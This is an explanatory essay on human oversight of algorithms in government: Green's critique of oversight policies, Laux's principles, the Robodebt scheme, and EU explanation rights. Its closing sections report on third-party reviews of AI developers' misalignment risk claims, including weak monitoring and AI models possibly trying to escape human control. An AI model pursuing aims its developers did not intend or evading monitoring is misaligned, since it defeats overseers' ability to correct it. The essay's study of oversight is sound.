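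If a welfare office's managers chose its software badly, an attentive caseworker can rescue some claimants but can't change the choice.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

Many governments still rely on caseworkers to oversee algorithms. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as the GDPR's Article 22 does. Fourteen emphasise officials' discretion to depart from an algorithm's advice. The other seven demand "meaningful" human input, which requires officials, among other things, to understand the output and weigh all the relevant information.

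Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to wrong advice, override good advice, and give more weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises, often without noticing. The evidence now looks more mixed. Call workers in Allegheny County did catch faulty risk scores, and overseers seem to do better when they have information of their own. The general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is therefore too strong, but Green's argument needs only the weaker claim that nobody should assume they can.

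Green argues that the policies also do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a system that nobody should use. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, at sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required warnings to accompany the score and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use them if they may not change any.

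The court has a partial defence, because a score can change the outcome of some close cases without deciding any case alone, and Loomis's case may not have been close. But a judge who is told that the score is useful and possibly biased still doesn't know how much weight to give it.

Green concludes that if policymakers would trust an algorithm only when officials often overruled it, they should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

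Relying on human overseers also shifts blame onto them. After police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. Green agrees that the investigators should have done better, but notes that the chief and the companies had put the system into use, and that the chief had said it was wrong 96% of the time. At that rate, detectives would have to reject 24 false leads for every true one. A system like that might still be useful if detectives reliably rejected the false leads, but the police would need evidence that they do.

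Green argues that better overseers could make matters worse. Critics of facial recognition object to mass surveillance as well as to false matches. If officers caught every false match, the critics would find it harder to argue that the police shouldn't have the technology. This is a serious problem, but only for people who have an objection besides error.

### Justify, test, then ask the public

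Green would require agencies to get permission before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. An agency would first write a report explaining why the algorithm is suitable. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, permission would depend on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much the decision needs individual discretion.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
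|---|---|---|
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only the algorithm decides | Mostly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only people decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

Checking whether a claimant is old enough for a benefit needs almost no discretion, so software can do it. Deciding whether someone is too ill to work needs a lot of discretion, so a welfare office would leave that decision to caseworkers alone unless it had evidence that software helps them decide better.

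To get that evidence, the agency would run experiments, first with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use the system. It would adopt the system only if decisions improved and the officials proved able to oversee it. It would also need a plan to monitor the officials afterwards, for example by checking whether they override the algorithm more often for one racial group than for another. None of the policies Green studied required testing people and the algorithm together before use. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine called on EU legislators to mandate tests of human oversight in the AI Act, but the Act as adopted doesn't prescribe any.

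The agency would then publish its report and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for this step is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Before city departments there use a surveillance technology, they must report on how they would use it, discuss it at a public meeting and get the City Council's consent. National agencies could follow the American "notice and comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how the final rule responds to them.

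Public review can also reveal information that the software's developers might not find in their data. A disability organisation reading the welfare office's report, for example, might point out that people with fluctuating illnesses often miss medical reviews because they are in hospital.

### Distrusting the overseers too

Green's remedy leaves open who checks the people who do the testing and approving. Johann Laux's answer is "institutionalised distrust". The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust democratic governments partly because elections, courts and limited terms of office are built on the suspicion that rulers may govern badly. Laux applies the same suspicion to overseers, whether caseworkers or auditors, because they may be incompetent or have reasons to do the job badly.

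Laux derives six principles from this:

- those who introduce a system and its overseers must justify both, preferably with test results;
- auditors should rotate, so that they don't depend on one client for repeat business;
- groups should make some decisions, in case one member is biased or corrupt;
- no oversight body should have unlimited powers;
- people should be able to appeal and go to court;
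- the public should be able to see how oversight works and how well overseers perform.

Laux cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more when told that a human was in the loop. A welfare office could gain that trust by hiring a reviewer who catches no errors, so it is important to be open about how well reviewers perform.

The principles can conflict. An auditor who moves on every two years may leave just as they begin to understand the system. Laux thinks the two people who must confirm a biometric match under the AI Act are too few to pool their judgements, and that adding a third would be better if the aim is accuracy. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts 10% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones, independently of the others. If two checkers must agree, they accept 1% of false matches but reject 19% of true ones. If a majority of three decides, both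 figures are 2.8%. The third checker makes the group more accurate overall but nearly triples the share of false matches it accepts, so someone who fears wrongful arrest should prefer two checkers.

Laux also warns against false certainty. A report can state how many injuries a system prevented, but a fairness score of 94% would hide the fact that someone had chosen one standard of fairness over another.

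### Cost, delay and capacity

A useful test of how well caseworkers catch the software's errors need not be expensive. To estimate the share they catch to within about ten percentage points, an office needs around 100 files with planted errors, and perhaps 100 files without errors to measure false alarms. At an hour and a half per file, that is 300 hours, or two months of one caseworker's time. Designing realistic files would take additional time. A national benefits agency could afford this, though a small charity might struggle to.

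Delay is a harder problem, because people suffer under the existing arrangements while officials deliberate. If an algorithm could cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42%, as the New York simulation suggested, every month of review would keep some people in jail unnecessarily. Green replies that rejecting one algorithm still leaves other reforms available. That is true, but it doesn't help a defendant if nobody is carrying them out. A better reply is to compare the proposed system with what officials do now, rather than with perfection, and to begin with a small trial. Green's default, which favours human decisions wherever the two considerations in the table conflict, seems too generous to human decision-makers, who have rarely had to pass such a test.

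Software updates make delay worse. If a supplier replaces the underlying model three times a year, a council could approve a version that has already been replaced. The office could run the same test on every new version and return to the council only if the results got worse or the purpose changed.

City councillors also have limited capacity for oversight, because they aren't software engineers and the agency will nearly always know more than they do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) describes how American administrative law deals with a similar gap. Courts usually can't judge whether an expert agency reached the right answer, but they can check whether it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons instead of inventing some afterwards. Similarly, a councillor needs no technical training to ask how many planted errors the caseworkers missed. Caputo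 also warns that if legislators and courts intervene too much in technical decisions, they lose the benefits of having delegated them.

Procedure works less well when an agency is prepared to mislead the people reviewing it. Something like that happened in Australia.

### How Robodebt lasted more than four years

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government began in 2015, and largely automated in 2016, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It used simple arithmetic rather than AI. Software compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their annual income according to the tax office. When the two didn't match, it sent them a request to explain the difference, sometimes for years long past. If they didn't reply or couldn't produce old payslips, it calculated a debt as if they had earned the same amount every fortnight of the year.

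Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and truthfully reported no income during 13 fortnights on benefits. Their annual income was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. The software would apply that average to the fortnights on benefits and calculate A$13,000 in unreported income. Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, so the average did not prove that they had underreported their income.

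Before the scheme, compliance officers had often checked such discrepancies by contacting employers. The government dropped that step and made the recipients find the evidence. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

Many people were in a position to object to the scheme. In late 2014, before it began, lawyers in the department responsible for social security law advised that debts based on averaging might not be lawful, but the 2015 proposal to ministers stated that no change in the law was needed. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior managers in 2017 that the debts were wrong, but she had no power to stop them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the same year but did not establish that averaging was unlawful, and a royal commission later found that officials had misled the investigation.

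The tribunal that heard appeals came closest. It could overturn a debt when someone appealed, but it could not stop the scheme. From March 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, and the government did not challenge them but kept using the method for everyone else.

Court cases finally stopped Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme. Victoria Legal Aid, which provides free legal help, brought test cases in the Federal Court in 2019. In September that year, the government's own Solicitor-General advised that the debts had no legal basis. The government stopped relying on income averaging alone in November, days before it conceded the case of Deanna Amato, and agreed in 2020 to repay A$721 million. The judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021 put the unlawful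 debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Requiring a caseworker to sign off on every debt would probably have achieved little. The caseworkers would have had to apply the same rule, and checking the sums would only have confirmed that the software had averaged correctly. This strongly supports Green's view that the decision to adopt a system matters more than the person reviewing its output. His remedy has a weakness, though, because officials who misled an ombudsman might also have left the awkward legal advice out of a public report. Whoever approves a system therefore needs the power to demand documents, as the royal commission had.

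### Notice, explanation and review

The people sent Robodebt letters could have corrected the software's assumption more easily than anyone else, because they knew when they had worked. But they had to learn about the problem in time, understand it, and reach someone who could change the result. Some letters went to old addresses, and the early ones didn't explain that the software would average people's income.

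Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that aren't fully automated, so it can help a claimant whose caseworker signed the decision.

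The EU AI Act's right to an explanation covers only the uses listed in Annex III, except for critical infrastructure, so a patient generally can't use it to ask about software that is high-risk because it is a medical device. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Its most important limit is that it doesn't entitle people to a new decision. To get one, a claimant needs an appeal under national law or the human intervention that the GDPR guarantees after some automated decisions.

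In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified what counts as an adequate explanation of an automated decision in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated them as too great a risk. The person asked the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, how it had reached that result. The Court held that under the GDPR the agency had to explain, in a form the person could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to their data. Telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not.

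An explanation of that last kind is useful because it shows people what to dispute. If the welfare office writes, "We would have continued your payment if you had attended your medical review", a claimant who was in hospital at the time knows to send proof of her stay. A list of 200 variables and their weights would not show her what evidence to send. But such an explanation can also mislead, because several facts may matter together and an office can choose to mention the one that is hardest to contest.

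The Court also limited the use of trade secrets as a reason for refusing disclosure, which was the reason SCHUFA had given for withholding its factors. A company that claims this protection can no longer decide for itself whether to disclose the information. It must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

### Who appeals, and how often they win

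Few Americans appear to contest a health insurer's refusal, though many who do succeed. KFF, a health policy research organisation, studied Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance for older Americans. It found that insurers refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. In plans sold through the public insurance marketplaces, fewer than 1% of refused claims led to an appeal, and insurers upheld their original decision in 56% of those appeals. In Britain, claimants have in recent years won roughly two thirds of tribunal hearings about the main disability benefit for working-age adults.

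None of these figures isolates decisions that involved AI, and a high success rate on appeal doesn't mean most refusals were wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some win because they add a document the first decision-maker didn't have. The Medicare figures show only that insurers reversed about 9.6% of their refusals. The other refusals include an unknown number of mistakes that nobody contested, perhaps because the patient was too ill or didn't know they could appeal.

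Appeals are a poor measure of how well a system works, but an office can supplement them by reviewing cases that nobody appealed. Suppose it stops 200 payments a month, 20 claimants appeal and 16 win. If caseworkers reopen a random 30 of the other 180 cases and find 6 errors, there are probably between 15 and 70 wrong decisions among those 180. The office should correct the wrong decisions too, and ask why it made them. Australia's benefits agency lost cases at the tribunal for more than two years without asking why its decisions were wrong.

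### Outside checks on AI developers

Outsiders can also check some claims made by the companies that build the most capable AI models. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

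Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced newer terms on 15 October, which give a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

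Redaction has also increased with access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had redacted material.

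Even so, readers learned things they would not have learned from Anthropic. The company had told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and an admission that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

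Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and holds no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Comparable ties might require an accountant to step aside from an audit.

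The point about independence deserves weight, but METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) published a review concluding that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. The point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can monitor and publish but can't halt a model. An overseer also needs that power, which belongs to Anthropic's management, or to a government that chooses to act on METR's findings.

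Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the more basic difficulty that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, whereas financial auditors can compare a company's accounts with established rules. Evaluators therefore have to use their judgement, and other experts can test that judgement only if they see the evidence. Companies have good reasons to keep some of it secret, since it could help competitors or criminals. A public regulator with a legal right to the evidence could examine it without publishing it. This would reduce dependence on companies' goodwill, but other experts would still be unable to check the conclusions.

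The US government has chosen a voluntary approach, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, which illustrates Cotra's concern.

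### How much say does the public get?

These arrangements inform the public far more often than they let it decide. Readers of METR's reports see its conclusions but not most of the evidence, and they have no say in what Anthropic does next. The accord is between companies and a president, and people in other countries, who also use these companies' models, have no representative in it.

Those countries can take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the United Nations General Assembly set up in August 2025 and opened to every member state. Human oversight is one of its listed topics, and meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Dialogue excludes military uses, and it leads to a summary by its co-chairs rather than binding rules. UNESCO's call for "inclusive public oversight" is also voluntary.

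The Cambridge ordinance gives the public more power than any of these, because elected councillors can refuse a technology before anyone uses it. How well this protects the people affected depends on whether councillors care about them, and disability claimants are a small minority of voters. A welfare office could give claimants a more direct role by letting disability organisations see its monthly figures and require an independent review when, for example, appeals by people with fluctuating illnesses succeed unusually often. These organisations wouldn't be elected and might neglect claimants who don't belong to them. But the power to require a review is modest, and the office could still argue its case to the reviewer.
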